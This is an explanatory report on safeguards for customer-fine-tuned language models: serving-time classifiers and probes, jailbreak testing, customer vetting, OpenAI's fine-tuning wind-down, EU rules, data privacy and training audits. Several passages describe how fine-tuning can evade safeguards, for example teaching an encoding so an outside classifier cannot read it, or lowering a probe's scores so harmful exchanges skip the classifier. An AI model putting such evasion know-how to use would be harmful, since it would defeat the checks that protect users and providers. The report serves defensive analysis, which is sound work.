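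Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It refuses one request in 2,000, so a retailer that receives 10,000 questions a month would have about five refused, and probably fewer if all the questions are about household appliances.

The compute savings are well established, but the evidence for better protection is thinner. The last row is based on one serious flaw found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of testing. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 such flaws on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds of testing. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers, but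 they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What covers tuned models today

Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues tested their classifiers on Anthropic's own models, not on models tuned by customers. On a commercial service, the safeguards for a tuned model depend on the provider and partly on the customer. Customers cannot change an outside classifier through their training data, but they can sometimes change it through their settings.

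Except for audio models, Azure's content filters cover all the models Microsoft sells directly, so they should also cover tuned versions of those models. The filters check requests and answers for the same four kinds of harm as Microsoft's check on training data, with optional detectors for jailbreaks and copyrighted text. But Microsoft describes all its default safety policies as configurable, and for some models in its catalogue it lets customers switch filtering off for individual deployments. Its monitoring for repeated abuse runs separately from the filters.

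**AWS.** Amazon Bedrock Guardrails work with fine-tuned models and with models hosted elsewhere, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The customer creates the guardrail, chooses and pays for its policies, and specifies it when calling the model. Customers can also choose which parts of a user's input to check, according to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. This control suits the retailer, which wants to protect its shoppers, but an abuser can leave the guardrail out.

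To guard against abusers, AWS has to rely on checks that the customer doesn't attach, such as the automated abuse detection it may run across Bedrock. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that check the traffic of customised Nova models for harmful content. The process is fully automated, so no person reviews requests or answers.

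Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for Gemini models as a barrier that stops harmful output without changing how the model behaves. Customers can configure some of these filters but not others, which Google Cloud includes by default. Tuning a Gemini model should leave both kinds intact if Google applies them to tuned models as it does to ordinary ones.

OpenAI's request classifiers serve a similar purpose to Anthropic's, but OpenAI describes them only for GPT-5 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests by risk and currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning, and can then lose access. OpenAI's self-service supervised fine-tuning covers the older GPT-4.1 family, so these classifiers don't appear to protect it.

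OpenAI bases some safeguards on how dangerous it considers a model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra safeguards only for models it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. This may be why GPT-4.1 gets less protection, since it can give less help with a weapon than newer models can. But a tuned GPT-4.1 can still write scam emails. The case for exempting tuned models would also be much weaker if providers let customers fine-tune their strongest models.

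OpenAI does some monitoring of tuned models. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) states that the company continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's safety guide says the company's checks cover all fine-tuned models, but it refers readers to the test OpenAI runs before deployment. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs cover all use of its developer platform by default, so harmful traffic from a tuned model should leave a record.

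Recording harmful answers doesn't block them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that customers filter answers themselves, using the free moderation tool or the moderation scores that OpenAI can return with each answer. An honest customer might do this, but an abuser won't. OpenAI will need to keep monitoring tuned models' answers for some time after it stops training new models for customers, because existing tuned models can run until OpenAI retires their base models.

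### What an outside classifier misses

An outside classifier has to be able to interpret the messages it screens. Anthropic trains its request classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, which helps when a user has to explain the code to the model. A tuned model may already have learned the code from the customer's training file, so the user doesn't need to explain it in the conversation. A provider could give the classifier examples from that file as context, though none of these studies tested that.

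Disguising requests and answers usually makes a model less capable, which gives the provider some protection. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that used such disguises. Fine-tuning can reduce this loss. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept much of its ability after learning an encoding.

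In March 2026, *Trojan-Speak* reported that adversarially fine-tuned models could get past classifiers like Anthropic's. Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply. The second version of its classifiers, which came out in January, may partly address the attack because it includes a probe, and the probe in *Trojan-Speak* kept working. The paper notes that providers do not yet offer unrestricted fine-tuning of the most capable models and warns that the danger will grow if they do.

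A classifier also covers only the harms it was trained to detect. Anthropic's classifiers detect help with weapons of mass destruction, so they would not flag a tuned model that recommended a Ponzi scheme. Microsoft's filters omit the same harms as its tests of tuned models, including fraud and malware.

A provider that wants one classifier for every kind of harm should expect more false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the full set of weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Their classifiers for chemical weapons alone had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though the researchers did not measure the two in quite the same way. False alarms were also more common on harmless questions about chemistry, so they will most affect customers whose work is close to a forbidden subject.

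Finally, a customer who downloads the tuned weights, as some hosts of open-weight models allow, can run the model without any classifier.

### Outside classifiers compared with probes

A classifier outside the tuned model can use only the text, while a probe relies on the model's activations, which the customer's training may have changed.

Combining a probe with an outside classifier works better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and an outside classifier agreed less than scores from two outside classifiers. The probe and the classifier therefore tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses. Adding the probe to a small outside classifier improved detection more than adding a second outside classifier did. Used alone, the probe almost matched the small classifier against a stored set of jailbreaks, though it flagged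 more harmless science questions.

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because it is much easier for an attacker to write a misleading prompt than to manipulate a model's internal activations. This is a good argument about people who only send prompts, but it is weaker for fine-tuning customers, since even ordinary tuning can make a probe unreliable, as Duan found.

The order of the checks also matters. In Anthropic's final design, the outside classifier examines only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe sends to it. If a customer's training lowered the probe's scores, harmful exchanges would never reach the classifier, and its independence from the tuned model would no longer protect the provider. Anthropic built this design for its own models, whose weights customers cannot change.

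Anthropic has also tested classifiers that retrain part of the guarded model. The best one adds only one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increases computation by about 25%. These classifiers depend on the guarded model's activations, so they would have the same problem on a tuned model.

For tuned models, a provider could put the small outside classifier first, as in the third row of the table, and run the probe alongside it. Every exchange would then get at least one check that the customer's training could not have altered. This costs roughly 8% as much as running the model, compared with 1% for the probe-first design.

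## Who may fine-tune, and how are abusers stopped?

A provider can also decide who gets an account, which models each customer may tune, and whether a customer who breaks the rules keeps access. Closed vendors do all of this, but they publish less about how they make these decisions than about their filters. The biggest recent change came in 2026, when OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service to everyone.

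### Which models each vendor opens, and to whom

OpenAI used to admit almost anyone who paid. In August 2024 it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to developers on every paid usage tier (the tiers depend mainly on spending). For about a month it also gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day, which normally cost $25. The ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used would have fitted easily into one day's allowance.

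OpenAI set stricter access requirements for fine-tuning stronger models. In 2025 it released reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, but only to organisations that had verified their identity, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*. Training cost $100 an hour. For GPT-5, OpenAI chose the customers itself, and its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning with "dozens of customers" ahead of a wider release. When OpenAI began closing the platform in May 2026, ordinary customers could still use the method only on o4-mini, according to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

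Under an arrangement announced in May 2026, Microsoft's customers can also tune OpenAI's GPT-5 with reinforcement learning, but only by invitation. Those interested have to ask their Microsoft account team.

Vetting customers matters more for reinforcement fine-tuning than for other methods, because the training file may contain no answers to moderate. Microsoft can see more of the process than Google Cloud can when a Google Cloud customer does the scoring on its own server. Most scoring rules on Microsoft's platform are text comparisons, instructions to one of two approved grading models, or short programs that run on Microsoft's machines without network access. Rules that call an outside server are still in private preview.

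In May 2026, Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024.

| Vendor and model | Who may start a job |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Organisations that had tuned before May 2026 and were still using a tuned model that summer |
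| OpenAI: GPT-5, reinforcement only | Customers OpenAI selected |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers already tuning them by March 31, 2026, at least until the end of that September |
| Microsoft: GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini | Azure subscribers with the right user role, until the base model retires |
| Microsoft: GPT-5, reinforcement only | Customers Microsoft invites |
| Google: Gemini | Google Cloud customers |
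| Amazon: Nova and Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers |

The strongest models are the hardest to get permission to tune. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements for its older ones. Restricting access to the strongest models limits the harm that a misused tuned model can do, whether or not the vendors intend it. OpenAI said it kept the GPT-5 beta small to refine the method, and Microsoft's guide gives no reason for its invitations.

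### What a check on the customer can establish

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. For a business, OpenAI may compare the legal name, address and registration number with official records, ask how the organisation uses or plans to use OpenAI's models, and screen it for compliance and other risks. For a person, OpenAI asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie.

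OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to a block. This makes it harder for someone who has lost an account to return under another company name. Applicants who fail verification can keep the access they already have, but OpenAI does not explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot override them.

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't show what it will do with a tuned model. A registered company can upload a harmful file, and an employee can do so without the company knowing. Microsoft's Foundry platform gives companies some protection against such employees. Ordinary users may be able to train a model there, but deploying it requires an owner's role. At the appliance retailer, a junior developer could run the training job, but a manager would have to release the model to shoppers. The customer assigns these roles, so they don't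 stop a dishonest company.

Vetting can also make the flags from later checks less reliable, even as it reduces the number of malicious jobs that get through. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious, the auditing agent caught 56 malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 999 harmless ones. Suppose vetting had turned away 80 of the malicious jobs and 2% of the harmless ones (invented figures). The agent would catch about 11 of the remaining 20 malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 979 harmless ones. About nine malicious jobs would get through both checks, compared with 44 without vetting. But the share of flags that were correct would fall from 5% to 1%, giving reviewers even more reason to stop taking them seriously.

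Inviting only a small group of customers avoids most of this problem. If 50 customers ran 20 jobs each, the agent would wrongly flag about ten jobs. Someone who already knew the customers could review those jobs in about 20 hours, at two hours each. The provider could scrutinize each job far more closely, but it would serve very few people.

### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning in stages. It is also retiring the base models, and tuned models stop working when their base models do.

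| Date | What changes at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5 shuts down, along with its tuned versions |
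| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with their tuned versions |

The last two dates leave customers little time to use what they tune. A retailer that finished tuning GPT-4.1 on January 5 could use the tuned model for nine days. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but only by arrangement with its sales team.

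OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown three months ahead. Its general policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. In the forum thread from May, one customer worried that they had wasted money on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini, and another predicted six months' notice.

In an email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI told developers that it was closing the fine-tuning service itself because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, prompting is now cheaper and faster, and it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages do not mention safety. One customer in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI was trying to save money, and another elsewhere suspected a shortage of computing power.

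OpenAI's explanation is plausible for customers who tuned a model mainly to get consistent formatting, since Microsoft also advises developers to try prompting first. It fits less well with OpenAI's 2025 description of fine-tuning as the "tailored option" for companies. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize says a few specialist firms train models more than ever, while most developers work on the prompts and tools around a model.

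Whatever the motive, the closure prevents abusers without an established account from creating fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI. But eligibility to continue depends on past activity, not trustworthiness, so a customer who had already tuned a harmful model and kept using it would have met both conditions. The closure also makes the remaining accounts more valuable to anyone who wants to buy or borrow one, though OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to buy, sell or transfer the keys that give software access to an account.

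Some of the demand will move to other companies. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data over before April 2026, when Microsoft expected to be the only company still tuning those two models. Hundreds of Microsoft's customers had already sent trillions of tokens through tuned versions, according to the post. Microsoft planned to run tuned GPT-4o models until March 31, 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training on them ends. Tuned models of the same kind will therefore keep running at Microsoft after OpenAI has switched off its own, and Microsoft's filters and monitoring will have to protect them. Other customers will turn to open-weight models, whose hosts set their own rules.

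### What customers agree to

OpenAI applies the same usage policies to fine-tuned models as to its other models. Business customers also agree not to use its services in ways that break the law or violate other people's rights, and not to use the models' answers to build competing AI models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* also warn that people who break or circumvent its rules and safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. On a plain reading, a customer who tunes a model to remove its refusals breaks this rule before asking it anything harmful, while a customer whose ordinary data weakened the refusals by accident has not tried to circumvent the safeguards. The two models might behave identically, so OpenAI would have to judge intent from the training file, the account's history and the customer's explanation.

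Customers may use answers from OpenAI's models to fine-tune models within OpenAI's own service, and to train classifiers that they do not distribute or sell. In its guide to supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI recommends collecting a larger model's good answers and training a smaller model on them. The permission also covers training a model on answers from another copy of the same base model, which is the case in which hidden traits pass most easily.

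Most customers build products for other people, and one tuned model can reach many of them. The job site Indeed used a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to help send about 20 million personalised recommendations a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses*. Those jobseekers had no contract with OpenAI, whose agreement instead makes the customer promise not to let its end users break the rules. If a shopper used a retailer's assistant to write threats, OpenAI could raise the matter with the retailer, which would have to deal with the shopper.

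The terms also give honest companies a financial reason to keep safeguards switched on. OpenAI promises to cover certain claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, that promise does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filtering or safety features, or had no right to use the material in its fine-tuning files. This will matter to a company with a legal department, but hardly to someone tuning a model to write scam emails, who doesn't expect a copyright claim.

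### From a warning to a closed account

OpenAI's most detailed account of enforcement explains how it treats customers differently from their users. The account covers requests to GPT-5 and later models, so it doesn't show what happens to a customer who misuses a tuned GPT-4.1.

After the first errors and the warning email, an organisation usually has seven days to stop sending high-risk requests before it loses access to the model. This gives an honest retailer time to find the shopper responsible. It also gives a dishonest customer more time to misuse the model, although the errors should limit what that customer can do.

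OpenAI can act against a single user if the customer attaches a safety identifier, which is a fixed code for each user, to each request. The customer can make this code by scrambling the user's email address, so that OpenAI never sees the address. OpenAI may first delay that user's answers. If it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the identifier completely.

Safety identifiers are optional, but they help a company with many users because they let OpenAI block individual users instead of the whole company. Without them, OpenAI sees the retailer's 10,000 monthly questions as coming from one source, and could cut off the whole company because of a few persistent abusers among its shoppers. Even with identifiers, the retailer has to stop blocked shoppers from opening new accounts, which would give them new identifiers.

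OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a chemistry teacher whom the classifiers misjudged would stay blocked under that identifier. OpenAI runs a special access programme for organisations whose legitimate work in the life sciences needs fewer restrictions, so vetting can also widen what a customer may do.

Safety identifiers don't help when the customer is the abuser, because the customer supplies them. OpenAI then has to act against the organisation, and closing its account takes away every tuned model on it. Since May 2026, an abuser who opens a new account can't use it to fine-tune, because new organisations can't create fine-tuning jobs. Before then, a ban's effectiveness depended on OpenAI recognising the same person again.

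OpenAI's guide does not give the number of organisations the company has blocked, or how many of them were using tuned models. The company's monitoring does reach accounts that fine-tune, as the warning to Fraser and colleagues showed, but these researchers did not try to hide what they were asking. Without counts of closed accounts, the reasons for closing them and the share of abusers who returned, nobody outside the company can tell how many people the threat of a ban discourages.

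### What European law adds

Contracts set the customer's duties to the provider, but in the European Union the law can also give the customer some of the duties of a model's developer. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

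The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Customers of closed models rarely know that figure. When it is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has provider duties only for the change it made.

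The retailer would fall far below it. If its 500 examples average 300 tokens each, three epochs of training would process 450,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights would need about 2.7 × 10^17 operations. The lower of the two substitute thresholds is about 120,000 times that number.

The test separates small customers from companies that rebuild a model at great expense, but it is a poor guide to safety because removing a model's refusals takes so little computing. A customer who repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment with ten examples would not take on a provider's duties under this test. European regulators would have to use other laws to act against the customer, or rely on the duties of the base model's developer.

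## How much of a customer's data may the provider inspect?

Several safeguards work only if the provider can read what the customer uploads, but customers often fine-tune on their most sensitive material, which may include patient notes, confidential legal advice or trade secrets. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that the need to protect such data slows the adoption of language models in healthcare and finance.

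Moderating the data, estimating its effect and running the auditing agent all involve processing the customer's file, even if no person opens it. Questioning the tuned model can also expose the data. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers, and advises customers to remove confidential material before training.

### What the providers promise

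By default, none of the four big services trains its general models on a customer's fine-tuning data, though an OpenAI account owner can choose to share it. The services differ more in what data they keep.

| Service | What it keeps | Can another company that developed the model see the file? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The file until the customer deletes it, and monitoring logs for up to 30 days | OpenAI develops the models itself |
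| Microsoft | The file until the customer deletes it, but no copy for safety tests | No |
| Google Cloud, for Gemini | A converted copy of the file, in the region where the job runs | Google develops Gemini itself |
| AWS | Nothing from the file after the job ends | No |

Microsoft runs its safety tests in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's other resources. Google Cloud stores the data in the job's region but may process it in other US or EU regions without the customer noticing. This matters to a hospital that is not allowed to send records abroad.

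OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it does not keep their prompts and answers. Fine-tuning does not qualify. These customers can still start a fine-tuning job, but OpenAI stores the training file until they delete it.

The published rules on human review mostly concern prompts and answers, not training files. Microsoft's reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They work on secured computers with temporary approval from a manager, and reviewers for European deployments are based in Europe. Google Cloud may store flagged prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees assess them. Its customers can ask to opt out, and those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

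Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes training in a separate project for each customer. Google staff needed a business reason to enter a project, and Google logged their requests.

When a cloud company hosts another company's model, the model's developer normally learns little about the customer. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft may give a developer the customer's contact details and usage volume, but not prompts or answers. AWS promises in *Customize your applications* never to share customisation data with model providers, so Anthropic does not see the files for Claude training jobs, even though AWS tests those jobs to enforce Anthropic's rules.

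### What those promises cost in safety

Suppose Microsoft approves a tuned model in January and someone uses it for fraud in June. If the customer has deleted the training file, Microsoft has a record that the model passed but no training data to show whether the customer deliberately weakened it.

Deleting files also prevents a provider from screening them again with a better detector, such as a newer model that can read some encodings GPT-4 could not.

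A provider also can't tell from a verdict that two accounts uploaded nearly identical data. Comparing data across companies is even harder. If OpenAI closes an account for uploading harmful data and the same person sends that data to Microsoft, neither company's published terms provide for comparing the two uploads.

The provider can retest the tuned model for as long as the customer keeps it. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can encrypt the model with their own key and withdraw AWS's access at any time. An abuser who did this would block further tests but also lose use of the model.

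A provider could recover some of what it loses by storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If it later became suspicious, it could ask the customer for the file and use the hash to check that it was the original. AWS already asks customers for information when it suspects abuse, and may suspend those who don't reply. The hash would not help if the customer claimed to have lost the file, though a provider could reasonably treat that as a warning sign.

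Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. It had decided that checking live traffic and then discarding it was no longer enough for these models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as hundreds of variations on one prompt, become visible only across many requests. The same reasoning applies to a customer who keeps altering a rejected training file until it passes.

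At first, customers who used Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now keeps the data and carries out any human review itself, according to its *Data retention* page. Google Cloud still requires customers to share the data with Anthropic, according to its documentation. None of these services offers Fable 5 for fine-tuning, so the rules do not yet affect training files.

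### A hospital whose notes fail the check

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarises psychiatric notes. It uploads 4,000 notes, and the provider's classifier flags the 240 that describe self-harm.

Microsoft's platform would automatically fail the job if the notes exceeded the severity limit, and would tell the hospital that self-harm content was the reason. No person would read the notes, but the hospital would have to remove the ones that matter most. If the provider allowed flags on 2% of a file (an invented limit), the hospital would have to delete 164 of the 240 flagged notes, and the finished model would have the least training data on the patients at greatest risk.

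**Human review.** A reviewer could see within minutes that clinicians wrote the notes, but opening each note breaches a patient's privacy. A reviewer who reads only a few could miss harmful examples. If 24 of the 240 flagged examples were harmful instructions, a reviewer who opened ten at random would miss all 24 about one time in three. Opening 30 would reduce that chance to about 3%.

A hospital could remove names and dates from patient notes before review, since a reviewer doesn't need them, but it might still be unable to let outsiders read the notes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms wanted their own trained staff to review flagged material. Having customers review their own data works for an honest hospital, but a dishonest customer would approve harmful data.

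The provider could grant this hospital an exemption that raises the limit for self-harm only. Ayala found that Microsoft's published rules don't allow this for training data. They do allow approved customers to switch off storage and human review of live traffic, though Microsoft warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate. If automated checks later find signs of severe abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to turn human review back on.

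An exemption for training files could work the same way, with a longer test of the finished model to check that it summarises accounts of self-harm without encouraging it. The provider would also have to guard against theft of the exempt account's credentials. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse of its models involved stolen business credentials, and such theft is hard to notice without monitoring traffic.

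### Can software check the data without letting people read it?

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields the data inside it from everyone else with access to the machine, including the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Screening a training file inside one could work like this:

1. The provider publishes its screening program, and the customer or an independent expert examines it.
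2. The customer uploads the file in encrypted form.
3. The protected hardware signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded.
4. The customer checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if the program is the published one.
5. The program reads the file, releases a verdict and erases everything else.

The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and publishing the program would help abusers test their files in advance. A provider might instead show the program only to the independent expert.

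Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to screening. Chrapek and Copik found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Training across many chips can slow down more, because the hardware also has to encrypt the traffic between them.

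Giving outsiders a reason to trust the software is harder. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that nobody outside Google can easily verify the company's protected AI service, because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are a problem because a provider has to improve its classifiers often, and each new version would need another examination.

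OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing systems for live traffic with the same goal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's stored prompts and answers. The customer either stores this data itself or holds the encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem, but the customer can share the content to appeal. Anthropic's system sends the flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

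OpenAI does not extend its system to fine-tuning jobs, and Anthropic describes its own only for model use. If a provider adapted one of these systems for training files, OpenAI's design would be safer, because Anthropic's would let a malicious customer investigate itself.

The auditing agent could also run inside protected hardware and release only its risk score. A score from 0 to 10 carries less than four bits of information, so it would reveal almost nothing about a patient. But most flagged jobs would probably be harmless. To clear those customers, reviewers would need to see the agent's evidence, which may quote the file. The provider could ask each flagged customer for permission to see the evidence, but this would burden many honest customers.

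The agent's model would also have to run inside the hardware. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Claude read files prepared for OpenAI's service. A provider that used another company's model to read real customers' files would be sending those files to a third party.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that needs no special hardware. It lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. A hospital could in principle run the provider's classifier on its own notes and prove that the result was acceptable. For now this is far too slow. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a system that adds up to 15 minutes when a model with 13 billion weights produces a single token. At that rate, a one-token verdict on each of the appliance retailer's 500 examples would take up to about five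 days.

### What still works if the provider cannot read the file

A provider that never sees the training data can still vet the customer, limit the training settings and mix its own refusal examples into training. It can also test the finished model and run classifiers on live traffic. It cannot moderate the data or use any method that scores training examples, unless these checks run inside protected hardware.

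A provider that doesn't inspect the training data loses much of its ability to find a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions. When an auditing agent could use only the standard harmful requests, it caught about a third as many malicious jobs as it did with the training file and all its tools.

A provider that hasn't seen the training file could still learn some of what it contains by comparing the model's activations before and after tuning, which often reveals the subject of the training. A customer who hid the file because its subject was secret would probably object.

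Hiding the training file from the provider affects serving-time classifiers least, because they don't use it. But they must read live requests and answers, which may be just as confidential. If a hospital insisted on hiding both the training file and this live traffic, the provider would have little left beyond customer vetting, training limits and tests of the finished model.

### Can customers check what the provider did?

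Customers can't see how the provider ran their fine-tuning job. A provider could train for fewer epochs than the customer paid for, substitute a cheaper model or plant hidden behaviour. Customers never receive a closed model's weights, so they can judge the tuned model only by its answers.

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE, which lets customers audit the provider's work without seeing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a hash of the base model. It then divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few updates. During training, it saves the numbers that pass into and out of each block and sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change its records later.

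Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results with the records, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer learns only whether they match. The chance of catching a dishonest provider is roughly:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − share of blocks checked)^(number of blocks altered)

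A customer who checked ten of 1,000 blocks at random would have about a 65% chance of catching a provider that had altered 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if the provider had altered one. Customers can improve these odds by choosing blocks to suit the threat. For example, to look for data that the provider slipped into training, they can check the block that receives the input at each update.

Training Qwen3 14B took 11% to 28% longer with AFTUNE, depending on block size, and Llama 3.1 8B took 18% to 36% longer. Rechecking one block of the Qwen run took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The provider also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples it processed. Running all the training inside protected hardware instead took about 31 times as long in the researchers' test, even for a small image model.

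AFTUNE can show that the provider did the agreed training, but it cannot rule out that the provider copied the hospital's notes. Its records also add to the sensitive data the provider holds, because they include activations computed from those notes.

Such an audit would also affect the provider's safeguards. If a provider quietly mixed refusal examples into the hospital's data, the audit could flag the change as tampering. The provider would have to write such measures into the agreed training plan, which would disclose its protections to both honest and dishonest customers.

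## Do hosts of open-weight models apply the same safeguards?

Several hosts of open-weight models describe fewer checks than closed vendors. They also let customers download the weights of their tuned models, which closed vendors never do. Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab reserve the right to monitor customers and suspend their accounts, but their terms don't commit them to moderating training data or testing tuned models.

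### What the hosts' documents describe

The table compares three hosts with OpenAI. Its sources are Together AI's May 2026 terms of service and its guide *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) for Tinker, and, for Foundry, Microsoft's page on how it handles data for models in its catalogue. "None described" means that these documents mention no such check. The host may still run one, or describe it elsewhere.

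| | OpenAI, closed models | Microsoft Foundry, catalogue models | Together AI | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data moderation | Yes | None described | None described, but the host may monitor use | The host may review data but has no duty to |
| Pre-deployment test | Yes, in 13 categories | None described | None described | None described |
| Serving-time classifier | Monitoring of tuned models; classifiers that block requests only for GPT-5 and later | Optional filter on requests and answers | None described, but the host may monitor use | None described, but the host may monitor use |
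| Customer vetting | No new customers since May 2026 | Azure subscription and user role | Minimum age of 13, accurate billing details | Open sign-up, no customers under sanctions |
| Usage policy | Yes | The model's licence | Yes, plus the model's licence | Yes, plus the model's licence |
| Download of the tuned model | No | No | Yes | Yes, for open models the host lists |

When a fine-tuning job finishes at Together AI, the result is a private model in the customer's project. The customer can deploy it with one command, and Together AI's guide mentions no safety test in the process. If training on the appliance retailer's replies had weakened the model's refusals, OpenAI's test might have caught this at the same stage. A Together AI customer who followed the guide would find out only by testing the model separately.

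Thinking Machines Lab's terms let it review a customer's use of the service and all the customer's content, including training data, by software or by hand. It may suspend an account immediately for breaking its rules. But under the terms, review is a right and "not the obligation", and customers are responsible for their own datasets.

Microsoft keeps the tuned model on its own machines, so it can still filter and withdraw it. According to the catalogue page, the filter may or may not be on, and the page doesn't mention checking the training data or testing the finished model. Microsoft describes both steps for OpenAI's GPT models, which it tunes on the same platform. A customer could therefore face stricter checks when tuning GPT-4o than when tuning an open-weight model.

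Amazon Bedrock also fine-tunes open-weight models. AWS's optional guardrails and its general right to look for abuse apply to both open-weight and closed models. Qwen Cloud allows many more epochs per job than AWS allows for Claude.

The hosts' usage policies prohibit many of the same uses as OpenAI's. Together AI forbids material that encourages crime or harms minors, and Thinking Machines Lab forbids fraud and the promotion of hatred or violence. Customers must also follow the licence of the model they tune. At Together AI, the licence prevails if it conflicts with the company's terms, so the permitted uses can depend on the model.

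Two of these rules would cause trouble for honest customers. Both companies forbid uploading medical information, so the hospital with 4,000 psychiatric notes could not use either service on standard terms, although Thinking Machines Lab signs separate agreements with large customers. Thinking Machines Lab also forbids threatening or obscene uploads, which could rule out the data a company needs to build a moderation tool if the rule is read literally.

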